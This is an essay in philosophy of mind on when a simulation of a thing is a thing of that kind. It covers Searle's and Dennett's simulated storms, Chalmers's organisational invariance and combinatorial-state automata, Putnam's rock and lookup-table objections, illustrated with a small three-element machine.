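# Organisational invariance: when a simulation of a thing is a thing of that kind

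## The objection that a simulation is only a simulation

A property is an organisational invariant when it depends only on the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers developed the notion of organisational invariance in the 1990s to defend the view that a suitable computer could have a mind. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), which he wrote in 1993, he argued that having a mind is a matter of patterns of causal interaction, and that a computation can specify them. The notion also gives a general answer to the older question of when a simulation of a thing is itself a thing of that kind.

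The objection that "a simulation is only a simulation" is the claim that a simulated mind would represent thought and feeling without having either. Philosophers call the system that a simulation represents its target. A simulation replicates a property of its target when it has that property itself and does not merely represent it. A computer model of a hurricane represents rain but makes nothing wet. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator, however, gives correct sums, which a shopper could use to check a bill. According to the objection, even a very detailed simulation of a human brain would be like the hurricane model in this respect, and not like the simulated calculator.

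### Searle's rainstorm and Dennett's hurricane

The best-known version of the objection comes from John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He does not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for testing theories of the mind. In his main argument, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English rules for matching Chinese characters with other characters. His written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

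The remarks about simulation come near the end of the paper, where Searle asks why so many people had believed otherwise. He says that nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He adds that no simulation of lactation or photosynthesis will produce milk or sugar, and he thinks that the mind depends on the brain's special causal powers in much the same way. In the paper, the rainstorm illustrates a conclusion that Searle thinks the Chinese room has already established, but later writers have often used it as an argument by itself.

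Two years earlier, in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978; also a chapter of *Brainstorms*, 1981), Dennett had used a simulated hurricane for a different purpose, to explain how simulations are useful. A hurricane program takes in descriptions of weather conditions and returns descriptions of what the hurricane does next. It is in effect an immense set of "if this, then that" statements, which the programmer derives from a theory of hurricanes. Writing the program exposes gaps in the theory, and running it quickly shows what the theory implies. Dennett compared expecting the program to soak anyone to "cowering before the word 'lion'".

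Dennett then imagines a pain program of the same type. The user types in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto somebody's left foot, and the computer types back that the victim hops about screaming. A sceptic complains that the pain is missing. Dennett adds output about nerve fibres, then a line stating that there is a pain in the left foot, then a florid account of how it throbs. None of this satisfies the sceptic, and Dennett thinks that none of it should. The program only describes pain, and nothing like pain goes on in a computer that prints such descriptions, just as no low barometric pressure builds up inside the hurricane computer.

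Dennett thinks the sceptic really doubts whether anyone could synthesise pain, as Friedrich Wöhler synthesised urea in 1828. In ordinary language, some synthetic or artificial things count as real and others do not. Synthetic urea is urea and artificial colouring is real colouring, but artificial flowers are not flowers. Dennett treats intelligence, like respiration, as a "purely functional notion", so whatever does the job is the real thing. He finds pain harder to classify. The concept is tied to birth, death and moral obligation, and it may be parochial in the way that Château Latour is. Château Latour has to come from a particular place and particular people, whereas anybody can make real vodka out of almost anything. So the first discussion of the simulated hurricane already included the idea that different kinds of thing have different conditions for membership.

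Hofstadter (1981), in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, took up Dennett's hurricane in a dialogue among three students. Sandy, who believes in thinking machines, at first defends the simulated storm as a real one. People inside a sufficiently detailed simulation would find it wet, and an outsider could see the devastation by looking at the computer's memory through the right "computational glasses". Chris replies that by this standard anything could count as a hurricane. Pat calls the simulation a shadow hurricane with no real one to cast the shadow. Sandy then admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane.

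Two of Sandy's points still hold after the retreat. If every simulation were a fake, a computer's calculations would have to be fake too, which is hard to believe when the machine gets the sums right. Thought also seems to be an abstract pattern, because it occurs in billions of physically different brains. Pat then asks how anyone could tell that the same pattern was present in a machine. Sandy relies on the Turing test, which a machine passes if its typed conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Chris objects that the test measures only outward behaviour. This is a good objection, because two systems can give the same answers through different inner workings, and a view based on inner pattern needs a way to specify that pattern.

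### Program, process and scene

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "simulation", which covers three different things. In the case of a weather centre's hurricane model, the first is the program text, which can exist without being run. The second is the running process, in which a machine's voltages change, its chips warm up, and a change in one memory location causes a change in another. The third is the scene that the process represents, with its flooded streets and 200-mile-an-hour winds.

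The storm in the scene is wet only in the way that the sea in a novel is wet, and there is no storm in the machine room. What the scene contains also depends on how people read the numbers. Reichert's blog essay *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument against the possibility of AI* (June 2026) gives the example of a weight on a spring and a swinging pendulum, which the same equations approximately describe. When a computer solves those equations, a given number can stand for the stretch of the spring or the angle of the pendulum, and nothing in the computer determines which. Showing the scene on a screen doesn't bring it into the room either. The swirling vortex on a forecaster's map is, in Dennett's phrase, "the tail that doesn't wag the dog", because the calculation produces the picture but doesn't depend on it.

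The program text is no better a candidate, since it does nothing by itself, and no defender of machine minds believes that a printout thinks. The running process, however, occupies a place, lasts for a time, and has earlier states that cause its later ones, so it can be an instance of something just as other physical events can. Whether a simulation of X is an X therefore depends on whether this activity in the hardware has whatever being an X requires. A simulated hurricane is plainly not a hurricane, because there is no wind or water in the circuits.

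A program by Terry Winograd, which Dennett mentions in a footnote, is a less clear-cut case of the distinction. It moved blocks about on a table and answered questions about them, but the blocks and the table existed only as data. Dennett wondered whether such a program was a doer or a describer. It was both, because it only described the movement of blocks but really did answer questions.

Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, accepted the objection from simulation while rejecting much else in Searle's case. He imagines engineers who had computers before they had aeroplanes. They could have tested designs in simulation, and the simulated planes would not have flown, but the first prototype built on the same principles might have. In the same way, Harnad writes, a simulation of understanding Chinese does not understand Chinese, and only a built device with the equivalent of sense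 organs and limbs could. His version of the objection depends on classing running simulations as abstract and formal, and built devices as concrete and physical.

That contrast fits a program text but not a running program, as Harnad concedes when he calls a running program a very special case of a built device, whose causal activity is the switching of circuits. In his thermostat example, a computer can replace the part of a heating system that controls when the furnace turns on, but not the thermometer or the furnace. A running process can therefore do some of its target's jobs and not others, and Harnad allows that thinking may partly be a job it can do. He says there is reason to suspect a formal similarity between thinking and computation, but no such reason for flying. Some of the processes in a thinking device might themselves be computations, and he regards how many as a question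 for research.

### Recipes and cakes

The difference between program and process also bears on a short argument Searle based on the Chinese room. Its first premise is that computer programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they manipulate symbols by form alone. The second is that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, or meaning, and the third is that minds have semantics. Searle concludes that implementing a program is not enough to produce a mind. Searle (2002) still treats the second premise as a simple logical truth. He also grants that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, so the two sides do not disagree about whether brain simulation is feasible.

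Chalmers answered Searle's short argument with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This conclusion is false, and it doesn't follow, because the premise about syntax is true of the recipe's text while the conclusion is about what happens when someone follows the recipe. Searle's argument makes the same mistake by moving from the program, an abstract object without causes or effects, to an implementation of the program, which is a physical system with both.

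The parody works less well against Searle's 1980 paper than against the short argument. The paper discusses instantiated programs, meaning programs that some system is actually running, and gives a reason for thinking that running them does not help. Searle says that the only causal power a formal program brings is the power to produce the next formal step. Anything else a machine does is due to the machine, and the same program could run on water pipes or, in an example of Joseph Weizenbaum's, on small stones and a roll of toilet paper. The baking comparison even seems to favour Searle, since a recipe specifies ingredients such as flour and butter, which help make the result crumbly, while a program doesn't specify what it must run on.

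The parody shows that programs being syntactic does not imply that their implementations lack minds. It gives no reason to think that every implementation of the right program has one. A defender of machine minds still has to show that a mind, unlike crumbliness, depends more on the pattern of causes that a program fixes than on the material that it leaves open.

### What the storm example proves

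A running simulation of a hurricane is not wet, although a hurricane is, so at least one property does not survive simulation. To extend this to minds, an objector needs one of two further claims. The first, that no property ever survives, is false. Reichert, who credits the example to a colleague, Shamil Chandaria, points out that a simulation of a pocket calculator's hardware can still do the calculations, although it lacks the plastic and the wires. Searle himself says that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality is what makes a mental state about something. A simulation of that adding machine would have the same calculating capacities.

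The other claim is that minds, like wetness, do not survive simulation. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, and the storm is no evidence for it. Reichert identifies two ideas behind the slogan when people use it as a complete argument. The first is that simulated consciousness is not consciousness. If "simulated" means "fake", this is true by definition and nobody on the other side denies it. The second is that a simulated brain is not a brain and so cannot be conscious, which assumes that only brains can be conscious. The calculator example doesn't prove the opposite either, since it shows that some properties survive simulation but doesn't establish whether consciousness is one of them. Reichert considers the rainstorm legitimate as a reminder that simulations do not automatically have the properties of what they simulate, and reads a recent paper by the neuroscientist Anil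 Seth as using it that way.

"Mind" is also too broad a word here, because the answer may differ for two sorts of mental properties. We characterise the first sort, psychological properties, by what they do. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a hostile review of a book by Chalmers, Searle (1997) illustrates the idea with a carburettor, which is anything that mixes air and fuel, whatever it is made of. According to functionalism, a belief that it is raining is likewise whatever state arises from seeing rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads a person to take an umbrella. Learning and remembering are also psychological properties in this sense.

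Phenomenal properties concern what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the hurtfulness of a pain or the look of red. Searle insists that a pain is an unpleasant sensation and that no list of its causes and effects captures that. Chalmers agrees, but accepts a functional account of the rest of the mind. Harnad makes a related distinction about understanding, separating the problem of how symbols come to stand for anything from the problem of how anyone comes to experience them as meaningful. The Chinese room thought experiment is persuasive partly because the man in the room lacks the experience of understanding Chinese.

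The definition of a psychological property largely settles whether a simulation can have it. If remembering is just having states with certain causes and effects, then a running process that has such states remembers. But some properties involve causes and effects outside the head, and a brain simulation without a camera or a body can't see rain or carry an umbrella. This is why Harnad puts such weight on sense organs and limbs. Phenomenal properties are harder because no definition settles whether a simulation has them. A simulated brain might have every state that plays the causal role of pain, and it would still make sense to ask whether it felt pain.

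Pain could therefore be like calculating, which a running simulation can do, or like wetness, which it cannot have. Nobody can say which without knowing what separates wetness from calculating. Chalmers proposes that the difference is whether a property depends only on causal pattern. Anyone who makes such a proposal has to explain both which properties a simulation loses and what about them explains the loss.

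## Causal topology and what it takes to share it

Testing whether a property depends only on causal pattern requires a definite criterion for when two systems have the same pattern. Chalmers calls the pattern of interactions among a system's parts its causal topology. It leaves out what the parts are made of and how they physically affect one another. He compares it to the topology of a graph or network. A map of an underground railway, for example, shows which stations are connected but ignores the distances between them. Causal topology also includes change over time, because it covers which states of which parts cause which later states.

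A property is an organisational invariant if every change that preserves a system's causal topology also preserves the property. Chalmers counts moving, stretching, distorting, expanding or shrinking the system among the changes that preserve its topology. He also includes replacing a sufficiently small part with another that does the same local job, such as a neuron with a silicon chip that has the same inputs and outputs. The links between parts can be replaced too, as when an engineer swaps a mechanical link in a telephone exchange for an electrical one, and so can anything else be changed if the pattern of interaction stays the same. Someone who replaced one part and one link after another could therefore end up with a system that contained none of the original material.

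### A machine with three parts

A small machine can illustrate the definition. It has three elements, a, b and c, each either on (1) or off (0). At each step, all three update together. Element a is on if exactly one of b and c was on, and off otherwise, while b takes a's previous value and c takes b's. In symbols, (a, b, c) becomes (b XOR c, a, b), where XOR means "exclusive or".

If only a is on, the state is 100 and the next state is 010. The system then passes through 101, 110, 111, 011 and 001 before returning to 100, a cycle of seven states. The remaining state, 000, leads only to itself.

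An electrician could build this machine from three relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Relays b and c would control the current to relay a as the upstairs and downstairs switches control a staircase light, and a timer would make all three relays change at once. A plumber could build it from three valves that use water pressure to open and shut one another. Three people could do it with flags and a whistle. At each whistle, Alice raises her flag if exactly one of Bob and Carol had a flag up before the whistle, Bob copies the position Alice's flag was in, and Carol copies the position Bob's was in.

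All three versions go through the same seven states in the same order, and all three stay at 000 if they start there. They also respond in the same way to interference. Suppose somebody switches c on while the state is 100. The state becomes 101, so the next state is 110 instead of 010. The relays and valves do this, and so do the people if a bystander lifts Carol's flag.

The relays and the people otherwise have little in common. The relays might weigh a few hundred grams, complete a cycle in a fraction of a second and give off a little heat. The people weigh as much as a piano and take perhaps half a minute per cycle. So having a cycle of seven states is an organisational invariant, and weight, speed and heat are not. Speed is excluded, even though it is a feature of how a system behaves, because the rule fixes only which state follows which, not how long each step lasts.

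Whether two systems share a causal topology also depends on the grain of the description, meaning how finely it divides them into parts and states. Alice contains billions of neurons and a relay contains a coil, a spring and some contacts, so at that level of detail they are nothing alike. If each system counts as a single part with a single state, the relays have the same topology as a brick. Chalmers accepts that any system has causal topology at several levels. For minds, he picks a level fine enough to determine the causation of behaviour, which in the brain is probably the level of neurons or something coarser. A claim that some property is an organisational invariant must therefore specify a grain. A coarser grain makes the claim stronger, because more systems will share the pattern.

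The current state matters as well. The relays and valves have the same topology, but if the relays start at 100 and the valves at 000, the relays keep changing and the valves never do. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share a causal topology at the relevant grain and are in corresponding states. To make the valves a functional isomorph of the relays, the plumber would have to set them to 100 as well.

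### From the pattern to a computation

Chalmers makes the notion exact with a theory of implementation, the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. Roughly, a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He begins with the finite-state automaton (FSA), an abstract machine with a finite list of internal states, inputs and outputs, and rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′). Such a rule means that if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O′.

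A physical system P implements an FSA called M if there is a mapping f from the states, inputs and outputs of P to those of M that meets the following condition for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) of M:

*If P is in a state s and receives an input i, where f(s) = S and f(i) = I, this reliably causes P to enter a state s′ and produce an output o′, where f(s′) = S′ and f(o′) = O′.*

Every formal rule must correspond to a reliable causal process in the object. Usually, many physical states map to one formal state. For example, a relay's contacts can be at many slightly different positions and temperatures and still count as "closed".

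An FSA describes the three-part machine poorly. It gives each of the eight states a label but doesn't represent the fact that 100 and 101 have the same values for a and b and different values for c. Chalmers therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, or CSA, whose internal state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each component has a finite number of possible values, and a rule determines its next value from the whole previous list and the input.

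To implement a CSA, a physical system must have internal states that divide into components, [s¹, s², …, sⁿ], matching those of the CSA. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the system, which Chalmers ensures most simply by giving each one its own physical region. The mapping f now takes the state of each part to the value of the matching CSA component. As before, whenever the system is in a state that maps to the left-hand side of a rule, it must reliably go into a state that maps to the right-hand side.

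The three-part machine has the formal list [a, b, c], no inputs or outputs, and eight rules, one for each state. In the electrical version, the regions are the three relays, and f maps a closed relay to 1 and an open one to 0. The condition can be stricter where an element depends on only a few others. For example, b depends only on a, so turning a on must cause b to come on at the next step, whatever states b and c are in.

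Chalmers considers the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) "a perfect formalization of the notion of causal topology". A CSA specifies a division into parts, the possible states of each part, and how these states depend on one another. Two systems then share a causal topology at a given grain if both implement the CSA that describes it at that grain. Other abstract machines, such as Turing machines and cellular automata, can be rewritten as CSAs. Whether a serial computer really implements the CSA of a brain it simulates is disputed, and so is how to treat quantities that vary continuously.

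### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

These conditions would be useless if nearly everything met them. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system (one that its surroundings can affect) implements every finite-state automaton. If the proof is right, a rock implements any automaton that a brain implements, and anyone who holds that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind must accept that rocks have minds.

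Searle made a similar claim in 1990, that the wall behind his desk could count as running the word processor WordStar. His argument is less detailed than Putnam's. As Sprevak (2012) reconstructs it in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ atoms, all in motion, so some pattern in their motion almost certainly has the same structure as the activity in a computer running WordStar. Sprevak notes that a reader could reasonably ask Searle to show that such a pattern exists. Putnam's proof provides a method for finding one.

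*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through Putnam's proof in detail. Putnam considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. He assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks are always reaching it. The total states it passes through can therefore be divided by minute into seven groups, s₁ to s₇, that do not overlap. Putnam's sample automaton alternates between two states, A and B. He defines A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", so the rock runs through ABABABA.

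If s₁ counts as 100, s₂ as 010, and so on up to s₇ as 001, the rock goes through exactly one cycle of the three-part machine in seven minutes. For a second cycle, from 12:07 to 12:14, we add the new states to the old definitions, so that 100 becomes "s₁ or s₈". The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

One could object that a state like "s₁ or s₈" is artificial. In 1996 Chalmers chose not to rely on this objection because he could see no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he thought the line had to be objective if having a mind was to be an objective matter. Sprevak adds that many legitimate physical states are also collections of dissimilar arrangements. For example, a rock can have the same total thermal energy in enormously many ways.

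Chalmers objected instead that Putnam's rock only happens to go through the right sequence. An implementation must satisfy what he calls strong conditionals, of the form "if the system were in state A, however it got there, it would go into state B." The rock does not satisfy these even for the transitions it actually makes, because a slight change in its surroundings at 12:03 could have pushed it into a state outside all of Putnam's groups. Putnam argued that the transitions were causal because an all-knowing observer could work out the rock's later states from its earlier ones. But this observer also knows the conditions at the rock's boundary at the later times, which comes close to knowing the later states in advance.

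The rock also has nothing corresponding to the rules the run did not use. In the three-part machine, 000 leads to 000, but that state never came up between 12:00 and 12:07, so Putnam's mapping assigns no state of the rock to it. The rock matches a trace, the record of a single run, and many different automata can leave the same trace.

### A machine that only plays back

The difference between matching a trace and sharing a topology is easier to see in a device more reliable than a rock. Suppose a pegged drum, like the one in a music box, controls three lamps. As the drum turns, the lamps show 100, 010, 101, 110, 111, 011, 001 and then 100 again. Someone who saw only the lamps could not tell this device from the relays.

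The difference appears when somebody reaches in and flips c. The relays' next state depends on the state they are now in, but the drum moves on to its next row of pegs regardless.

| State before interference | State after flipping c | Next state of the network | Next state of the playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 110 | 010 |
| 010 | 011 | 001 | 101 |
| 101 | 100 | 010 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 | 011 | 111 |
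| 111 | 110 | 111 | 011 |
| 011 | 010 | 101 | 001 |
| 001 | 000 | 000 | 100 |

The two devices differ in every row, always in the value of a, because a is the only element whose next value depends on c. In the last row the difference is permanent, since the network stays at 000 while the playback restarts its cycle. The lamps do not influence one another, and their shared sequence comes entirely from the drum.

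Chalmers similarly argues that a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life would not be a cognitive system, although it could go through the same sequence of states as he does, because cognition requires "at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way".

Bishop, a cyberneticist at the University of Reading, answered in 2002 with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite time every open system, such as the rock or the drum, implements the trace of an automaton running a particular program on a particular input. This is consistent with Chalmers's definition, which requires more than a trace, but it matters to anyone who thinks that a mind depends only on what actually happens in a system. Chalmers acknowledges that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a difficulty of this kind in 1989. Blocking an idle connection changes what a system would have done in other circumstances,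 and so changes its computational organisation, but it is hard to believe that this could alter the system's experience at that moment. Chalmers's 1996 paper leaves the problem for another occasion.

However, the requirement is well motivated as a definition of causal topology. Cause and effect normally involve what would happen under other conditions, and an engineer would flip the relays to find out how they were connected.

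The requirement also looks extremely demanding. The three-part machine has eight states, and each could in principle lead to any of the eight, so there are 8⁸, or 16,777,216, possible sets of rules, only one of which is right. Chalmers did the same calculation for a CSA with 1,000 elements, each with ten possible values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, each with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible successors. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy the rules is therefore less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰³ zeros.

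This count is less decisive than it looks because it gives the odds for one mapping chosen in advance, whereas Putnam examines the object first and then constructs a mapping to fit it. Similarly, a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win unless its owner can fill in the numbers after the draw. Chalmers wrote in the 1993 paper that the demand for reliable transitions "does all the work" of excluding false implementations, but three years later he showed that this demand is not enough to exclude them for finite-state automata.

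### A clock and a dial

Chalmers's own construction uses two ordinary components, a clock and a dial. A clock, in his sense, is anything that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. A dial is anything with many possible settings that stays where somebody puts it. He proved that any system with both implements every FSA without inputs, even when it must satisfy the strong conditionals.

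A counter and a knob are enough for the three-part machine. With the knob at 1, counter readings 1 to 7 stand for the seven states of the cycle in order, 8 stands for 100 again, and so on. With the knob at 2, every reading stands for 000, the one state outside the cycle. All eight rules then hold reliably. If the device were in 101, with the knob at 1 and the counter at 3, 10, 17 and so on, it would go on to 110. If it were in 000, it would stay there. The counter has to keep counting indefinitely so that every state has a successor, but Chalmers does not think this especially unrealistic.

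Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has exactly one successor, so the automaton can only follow unbranching paths that end in cycles, a structure that a counter and a knob also have.

Inputs allow branching, because the next state then depends on which input arrives. Putnam conceded that a rock does not implement every automaton with inputs and outputs, because it lacks the right ones, but he argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs would implement every automaton that shared them. This argument also fails in its original form, because it covers only the inputs that actually arrived. Chalmers again found a way to repair it, provided the system has a dial and an input memory, which is a component, such as a tape recorder, that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs.

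In a consequence Chalmers called "quite counterintuitive", a machine that always outputs zero can implement the same automaton as one that works out whether an input number is prime and then outputs zero either way. The first machine does so if it has a recorder and a dial attached. Likewise, two people who behaved the same way in all circumstances would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and had a dial in a pocket. A theory that ties minds to FSAs would then barely distinguish having a mind from behaving as if one had one.

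### Separate parts

Chalmers avoids this problem by using the CSA, which requires the system to have separate parts. In the device with the counter and the knob, no part plays the role of c. With the knob at 1, a is on when the counter reads 1, 3, 4 or 5, b is on when it reads 2, 4, 5 or 6, and c is on when it reads 3, 5, 6 or 7, so all three depend on the same counter. Turning c on in state 100 requires moving the counter from 1 to 3, while turning c off in state 001 requires leaving the counter alone and turning the knob. In the relay version, c is a particular relay, so changing c means changing only that relay.

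Without this requirement the CSA would add nothing. Sprevak shows how easily one can turn a CSA into an FSA by coding each list of values as a single number. If a, b and c become the exponents of 2, 3 and 5, the state 100 becomes 2, 101 becomes 2 × 5 = 10, and 000 becomes 1. The cycle is then 2, 3, 10, 6, 30, 15, 5 and back to 2. The coded rule keeps everything in the original, but a system that goes through eight states in the right order will satisfy the coded rule whether or not it has three parts. Sprevak therefore considers the demand for independent components the most important part of Chalmers's account.

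Chalmers tried to construct a false implementation that also had separate parts by giving each part its own memory. Each part has to record the histories of all the parts, because otherwise a could not respond to b and c. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times their original length. Chalmers concluded that a false implementation of a CSA complex enough for a mind would outgrow the known universe within the equivalent of a fraction of a second in a brain's life.

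He did not think this fully solved the problem. The exploding system still satisfies his definition, although it seems to lack the structure of a real implementation. He suggested that the definition might also require a uniform causal mechanism underlying each transition and states that are causally relevant to what the system does. He was unsure how to formulate either requirement and left both for later work.

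Chalmers's proposal that each component should occupy its own region is also too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a stored value from place to place and tracks it with a pointer. Sprevak adds the examples of radio signals at different frequencies, which can share the same space, and the mercury delay lines of early computers, in which pulses travelled one after another through the same tube. The components of these systems can vary independently without each having its own region. Chalmers agreed that a weaker condition might be enough, but did not claim to have found one.

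### The objections of 2012

When the *Journal of Cognitive Science* finally published Chalmers's 1993 paper with commentaries, several critics argued that the CSA did not escape the problem. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to those Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. The three-part machine is such an automaton. The objection also affects Chalmers's claim that a CSA without inputs could capture the organisation of the brain of someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed but still has a mind. Matthias Scheutz, another of the critics, had already argued more broadly in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999) that no account that merely matches physical states with formal states can overcome Putnam's result. He proposes replacing implementation with a notion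 of realising a function, developed from physical theories.

Sprevak offers a construction that gives every component its own region. He takes as many neighbouring regions of a rock as the CSA has elements, which is three for the three-part machine. Each region is itself an open system, so by Putnam's result it implements any FSA. He treats whatever happens at the borders between regions as their inputs and outputs, and interprets the borders as freely as Putnam interprets the rock. Each region then appears to respond to its neighbours as the rule requires, and the rock as a whole appears to implement the CSA.

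This construction shows only that the rock can go through the right lists of values in separate places. Sprevak says it is not hard to extend it to what would have happened in other circumstances, but he does not do so, and much of the difficulty lies there. Each physical state of the region for a occurs only once in the actual run, alongside one combination of b and c. The region would also have to respond correctly if that state had occurred with any of the other three combinations. The same requirement made Chalmers's own false implementations grow so fast. But Sprevak's underlying objection does not depend on the construction. Chalmers needs an objective account of what makes two components independent, and his account, in terms of regions, excludes some real computers.

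Other criticisms concern the CSA as a general theory of computation. Sprevak points out that a Turing machine has a head that follows instructions and a tape that holds data, and that rewriting it as a CSA puts both into one long list without distinguishing them. Miłkowski (2011) largely agrees with Chalmers's structural analysis but finds that Chalmers gives too little attention to what is actually implemented. These criticisms are weaker against the CSA as a measure of causal topology, which is supposed to leave out what kinds of parts a system has.

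Brown's observation that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step is more troublesome. The rule for an element may be any function of the whole previous state, so one step can leave out a great deal of causal structure. A CSA for a brain would have to use short steps and simple dependencies to describe how the brain works and not just which state it reaches.

Some philosophers would exclude the rock by adding a condition about meaning. Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states are about something, and that rocks and hurricanes do not compute because they lack such semantic properties. Sprevak also favours a condition on what the parts of a system represent. On such a view, two systems could share a causal topology although only one of them computes. Chalmers had rejected this approach in 1993. He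 argued that an engineer could build a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules, and that there would be a fact about whether the engineer had succeeded, even though the machine had no sensible interpretation. He also thought that meaning was too poorly understood to support a theory of computation and itself needed a foundation.

In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers admitted an error in his earlier treatment and appealed to natural state-types to restrict which physical states a mapping may use. In 1996 he had declined to rely on this reply to Putnam. The restriction handles the simple cases well. Someone could recognise a closed relay, an open valve or a raised flag without knowing the rule of the three-part machine, but nobody could pick out the group of states that counts as 100 in Putnam's rock without first recording what the rock did and consulting the rule.

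Under the restriction, whether a system has a given causal topology depends partly on its physics, because physics determines which of its states form natural types. The same machine can still be built from relays, valves or people, since each material only has to supply some natural states and they need not be the same ones. The weak point, which Chalmers identified in 1996, is still the lack of a precise and objective test for which states are natural. Relays and rocks are easy to classify without such a test, but a stored value that moves around a computer's memory is not, because the physical states that count as that value may be scattered over thousands of locations.

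## The rule and its logic

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the book that Searle reviewed, Chalmers proposed a rule that separates wetness from calculating. A simulation of an X is itself an X "precisely when the property of being an X is an organizational invariant". This condition is both sufficient and necessary, so if being an X is not an organisational invariant, a simulation of an X is not an X.

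His example of a property that survives is having a causal loop, in which the state of one part affects other parts and, through them, its own later state. The three-part machine has one, because a affects b, b affects c and c affects a. If a program keeps a, b and c in three memory cells, and each cell's content really affects the next, the program has one too. Being a hurricane is not such a property, since the same interactions carried out very slowly among a large set of billiard balls would not be a hurricane.

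### The argument in steps

Chalmers's case for saying that a simulation keeps every organisational invariant comes down to five steps:

1. Being an X depends only on causal topology, at some grain.
2. A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) can specify the causal topology of any given X at that grain.
3. The right sort of simulation of that X implements this CSA.
4. Whatever implements the CSA has the causal topology of that X.
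5. So the right sort of simulation of an X is an X.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Step 4 is true by the definition of implementation. Step 2 holds as long as the X has finitely many parts with finitely many relevant states, and Chalmers thinks biological systems meet this condition because they cannot realistically depend on infinite precision. The disagreement is therefore about whether being an X depends only on causal pattern, and whether the simulation has that pattern.

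Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, put nearly the same argument into symbols. For a physical system P, let K(P) be its causal organisation, meaning its states, how they follow one another and how they respond to interference. Suppose that some property Q, such as having a certain experience, depends only on this organisation, so that Q(P) = F(K(P)), where F gives the same result for any two systems whose organisation matches. If a simulation M matches a brain B, then F(K(M)) = F(K(B)), and so Q(M) = Q(B). Kanai and Ma admit that this proof "carries no hidden work". The substance of the argument is in the definition of a match and the assumption that Q depends only on K.

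Kanai and Ma also give a version for imperfect matches, since no program will copy a noisy brain exactly. If the difference in Q is never more than L times the difference in K, a small error in the simulation produces only a small error in Q. If L = 2, a mismatch below 0.01 in organisation means a mismatch below 0.02 in the property. This result also assumes, rather than proves, that Q changes smoothly, and some organisational properties do not. For example, the three-part machine has a state that it never leaves, 000. Changing one of its eight rules so that 000 leads to 100 removes the only such state. They don't say how anyone would measure either difference for consciousness.

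### Simulations of the wrong sort

Chalmers's wording of the rule covers simulations in general. But when he applies it to experience, he refers to "the right sort of simulation", and in the 1993 paper he required the simulation to be "appropriately designed". He needs this condition because a simulation can track its target very well without sharing its topology.

The philosopher Ned Block's best-known example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a huge table. Chalmers cites such tables as a reason not to base the case for machine minds on the Turing test, since a system could behave the right way without having a mind.

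Kanai and Ma use a machine small enough to check by hand to show what a lookup table lacks. The machine has two on/off elements, x and y, and an input u. At each step x takes y's old value, and y becomes x XOR u, using the old value of x. The output is x. If both elements start off and the input is a single 1 followed by 0s, the outputs, including the one before the first update, are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on.

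A computer can simulate this machine with two registers, memory cells that it overwrites at every step. If someone sets the register for y to 1, the later outputs change exactly as they would if y were set to 1 in the original machine.

A lookup table can also give the right outputs. It stores the correct outputs for each of the 1,048,576 possible streams of twenty inputs. Unlike the pegged drum, which plays back one run whatever the input, the table responds correctly to any input it covers. But nobody can set y to 1 in it, because no part of the table does y's job, and the entries have no effect on one another. The table therefore has a different topology from the machine, even though it behaves the same way in every circumstance an outsider could arrange. Kanai and Ma add that someone could build a table whose parts affected one another in the right way, but it would then be a working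 copy of the mechanism and not just a table.

Their remaining example is harder to classify. An engineer can lay the machine out as a one-way circuit with a new pair of elements for each moment (x₀ and y₀, then x₁ and y₁, and so on). Twenty steps take 42 elements, and the outputs are all correct. Changing y₃ changes the later elements as it should. However, holding y at 1 throughout means fixing one part of the register machine but every y element in the circuit. The circuit also has no causal loop, because no element affects its own later state. So even Chalmers's example of a property that survives simulation depends on the proviso.

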